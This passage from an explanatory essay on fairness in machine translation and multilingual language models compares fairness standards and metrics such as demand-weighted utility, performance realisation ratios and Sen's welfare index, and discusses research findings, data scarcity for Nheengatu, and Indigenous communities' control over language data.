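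| C | 1 million | 42 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Average | | 64 | 58 | 68 | 68 |

Model X raises the average by 10 points but widens the gap between A and C from 40 points to 50. Model Y has the same average as X and a much smaller gap. The next table shows the results under each standard, with 60 as the minimum usable score. The last row shows how much the three scores vary after each is divided by the typical score for that language.

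| Standard | Measure | Old model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Gap between best and worst (lower is fairer) | 40 | 50 | 23 |
| Minimum level | Languages scoring at least 60 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of speakers | Average weighted by speakers | 77 | 92 | 81 |
| Need | Lowest score | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Equal return | Variation in score ÷ typical score (lower is fairer) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

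X is worse than the old model only if we judge by equal quality. But keeping the old model would mean worse translation in all three languages in order to keep the gap smaller. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It is a strong objection, but a wider gap can itself do harm. If businesses and schools find it ever easier to work in A, speakers of C may have to use A more often, even though translation into C has improved.

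The choice between X and Y depends on the standard. X is better for the largest number of people, while Y brings every language up to the usable level. Under equal return, X is preferable and Y is the least fair of the three, because Y does far better in C than other models do. Calling that unfair to C seems perverse, so a developer using this measure should check whether the variation comes from unusually bad or unusually good results.

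### Weighting quality by demand

Researchers have turned several of these standards into formulas. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, combine the quality of a technology in each language with the demand for it:

utility u = performance / best possible performance

demand d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

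M = sum of d × u over all languages

Here n is the number of speakers. With τ = 1, demand is proportional to n, so Hindi counts for far more than Mam, while with τ = 0 every language counts equally. M runs from 0, when nobody benefits, to 1, when the technology is perfect in every language.

The choice of τ changes which languages should come first. Weighting languages by their number of speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Weighting all languages equally favours small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia. A weighting between these two favours large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

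M is an average, so it can't show how unevenly quality is spread. With τ = 0, models X and Y both score 0.68, although C gets a usable translation only from Y. Blasi and colleagues measured translation performance with BLEU, which is not comparable across target languages. Their finding that average performance was higher across the world's speakers than across its languages probably still holds, because most languages had no system at all and counted as zero.

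Blasi and colleagues also asked why research neglects so many languages. The economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations, so researchers had little professional reason to add more languages. These results cover language technology in general, not only translation. In *GlobalBench*, a later project that tracks progress across languages, Song, Khanuja and colleagues also blame uneven resources and weak incentives.

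A single score for each language can also hide differences among its speakers. Blasi and colleagues found that utility in a question-answering test was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

### Are better models fairer?

The measure of equal return in the example comes from Hu and colleagues. They first fit an equation to published scores:

score = overall average + language effect + task effect + model effect + random variation

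The performance potential is the score of a typical model on a given task in a given language, found by leaving out the model effect and the random variation. The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by this potential, so 1 means typical performance. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their average, and a lower value means the ratios vary less across languages and tasks.

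Hu and colleagues applied the method to 13 models and variants on 11 sets of tests, such as answering questions and labelling parts of speech. None of the tests was a translation task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
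| gpt-4-32k | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| gpt-4-32k, questions translated into English | 1.11 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 performed slightly better than the much older mBERT but was less even across languages, so a better model is not always a fairer one by this measure. Better models did tend to be more even, though. This held among OpenAI's models, and across all 13 variants the correlation between performance and variation was about −0.5. Translating the questions into English first more than halved GPT-4's variation, which suggests that good translation can reduce inequality in other tasks.

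*Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* (Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard, 2022) reported that XLM-R guessed missing words better than mBERT but with larger differences between languages. The published figures hardly support the claim of larger differences, since the spread across four European languages, averaged over four groups of speakers, was 2.6 percentage points for both models.

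Hu and colleagues also calculate how well each language could score on an average task, which they call language potential. This corrects for the difficulty of the tests a language appears in. Haitian Creole ranked 10th of 53 languages by its raw average, because it appeared only in an easy test, but 34th by language potential. Other rankings are less convincing. Japanese came 49th, just below Quechua, although it has far more text. The equation assumes that a hard task is equally hard in every language, which may not be true for Japanese.

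The larger problem is that a language's potential is an average over existing models and does not depend on the amount of data. If every developer neglects Yoruba, its potential falls and each of those models looks fair. A prediction based on the amount of training text would be closer to what equal return requires, but most developers don't publish the amounts.

### How much of the gap is predictable?

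Uppadhyay and colleagues criticise measures such as the coefficient of variation because they measure how uneven the scores are but not how good they are. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, has the same limitation, since a model that is equally weak in every language gets a perfect 0. The coefficient is the average difference between the scores of two languages picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average score.

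One alternative is the welfare index of the economist Amartya Sen, which multiplies the average score by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. In the example above, the index is 49 for the old model, 57 for X and 63 for Y. By this measure, X is an improvement on the old model despite its wider gap, and Y is a larger improvement.

The main aim of *DEPART* is to explain the gaps. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models on 15 sets of questions in up to 63 languages. They estimated how much languages typically differ once the model and the test are taken into account, and then how much of that difference remains after adding each language's resource level, script, family and distances from English:

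share explained = 1 − (remaining difference / original difference)²

| Type of task | Original difference, in points | Remaining difference | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and knowledge | 7.8 | 3.5 | 79% |
| Reasoning | 8.8 | 2.1 | 92% |

The shares are uncertain, with 90% ranges of 57% to 93% and 73% to 99%. Script and family are also flexible explanations, since a family with only one language in the sample can account for much of that language's score whatever the real cause. None of the distances from URIEL had a clear effect of its own, so the result does not show that grammatical difference is responsible.

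The strongest single predictor of a model's scores in a language was how similarly it represents that language and English internally. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. The similarity may contribute to good performance, but it may equally be a result of good training.

*DEPART* covers translation only in an appendix, which combines it with summarisation and is limited to 12 languages. Similarity to English predicted better scores there too, but the sample was too narrow to estimate how much of the variation in scores this similarity explained. The figures of 79% and 92% are therefore not direct evidence about translation. They also measure how predictable the gaps are, not whether anyone could have avoided them.

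### Does the cause change who is responsible?

It is easiest to hold a developer responsible when it could have chosen differently. Mistral's tokeniser needs far more tokens than Gemma 3's for the same Khmer text, and this results from its design. The usual defence, that a vocabulary of fixed size has to leave something out, is weaker if the developer has the resources for a larger vocabulary, which helped both high-resource and low-resource languages in Omnilingual MT.

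Some unfair designs can be corrected with little loss of quality. To save money, a company can send each request to a small model and pass it to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The share of questions that reached the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Sending the same share from each language removed this difference and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. It did not guarantee equal accuracy across languages, and the experiment did not include translation.

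Missing data is harder to blame on a developer, because the shortage often has a long history. Nheengatu was once the common language of the Brazilian Amazon. The authorities banned it in 1757 and imposed Portuguese, and later upheavals killed or displaced many of its speakers. Between 6,000 and 10,000 people speak it today. Developers did not cause this, but they may still have some duty to help, because they profit from other public text or because they can help at modest cost.

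Improving machine translation for a language like Nheengatu takes mostly human labour. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models trained on about 14,500 sentence pairs in Portuguese and Nheengatu. One training run of the smaller model took about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor. The most important source of data was a translation of Brazil's constitution, which had taken fifteen Indigenous translators two years. A company that wanted to improve translation for such a language would probably achieve more by paying translators than by adding computing power.

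If a language's free word order means that a model needs more text, equal translation quality costs more, but the speakers still have a claim to it. Structural difficulty seems the best excuse for lower quality because nobody chose the grammar of Turkish or Tamil, but the speakers did not choose it either, and no language has proved hard to translate under every model design. The main question is how to spend limited money. Someone who favours priority by numbers would spend it where each unit of improvement is cheapest, while someone who favours a minimum level of quality would pay more to improve the languages still below it.

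The cause of a translation error matters much less to a court or hospital that uses the translation. In 2018, a Pennsylvania police officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for consent to a search, although there were professionally translated consent forms in his car. The Professional Interpreter reports that the courts excluded the evidence. The officer did not need to know why the software made mistakes to know that the forms were safer.

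### Who decides whether and how to translate?

All these standards assume that better machine translation benefits a community, but some communities first want a say in whether it does. Carraro and colleagues note that developers rarely ask speakers whether the output is worth reading. One large system includes 1,600 languages, but inclusion doesn't mean the system serves a language's speakers well, and Nheengatu was not on the list in August 2026.

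Even the choice of spelling can be political. Writers of Nheengatu use at least four spelling traditions. Only about 14% of the distinct words in the training data have more than one spelling, but these words make up 70% of the running text. Any spelling a model produces will look unfamiliar to some readers, so Carraro and colleagues leave the choice of standard to the community and preserve the original spelling of every sentence.

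Some language communities also want control over the data used to build language tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speech to build its own tools and has declined to give them to large technology companies. It argues that Māori should benefit from the data and decide how others use it. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, published in 2019, similarly include collective benefit and authority to control. These principles conflict with the usual practice in machine translation, where developers gather whatever text they can find on the web.

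A community may also not want its language translated into a dominant one, because translation could expose religious or private material to outsiders or help the authorities watch its members. Context cites a 2019 report that US officials were instructed to use Google Translate to check refugees' social media posts. Because models usually translate into English better than out of it, officials may be able to read a community's posts before translation is good enough for its members to read official letters.

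Excluding a language from training data also does harm, and the people harmed may not be the ones who made the decision. A language academy or council of elders could reasonably withhold recordings of ceremonies, but withholding all text might leave a migrant in a foreign hospital with instructions only in English. Speakers may disagree about this, and it is often unclear who can consent on behalf of a language with millions of speakers in several countries.

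The conflict is smaller when a community decides separately about each kind of text and each use. It can allow developers to train on news and school books but not on sacred texts, or license its data for health information but not for surveillance. Such limits are hard to enforce once a model's weights are public, which is a reason to agree on them before training. A community can also refuse machine translation without giving up other language services. For example, a Mam speaker still needs an interpreter in court even if their community does not want to help train a model.
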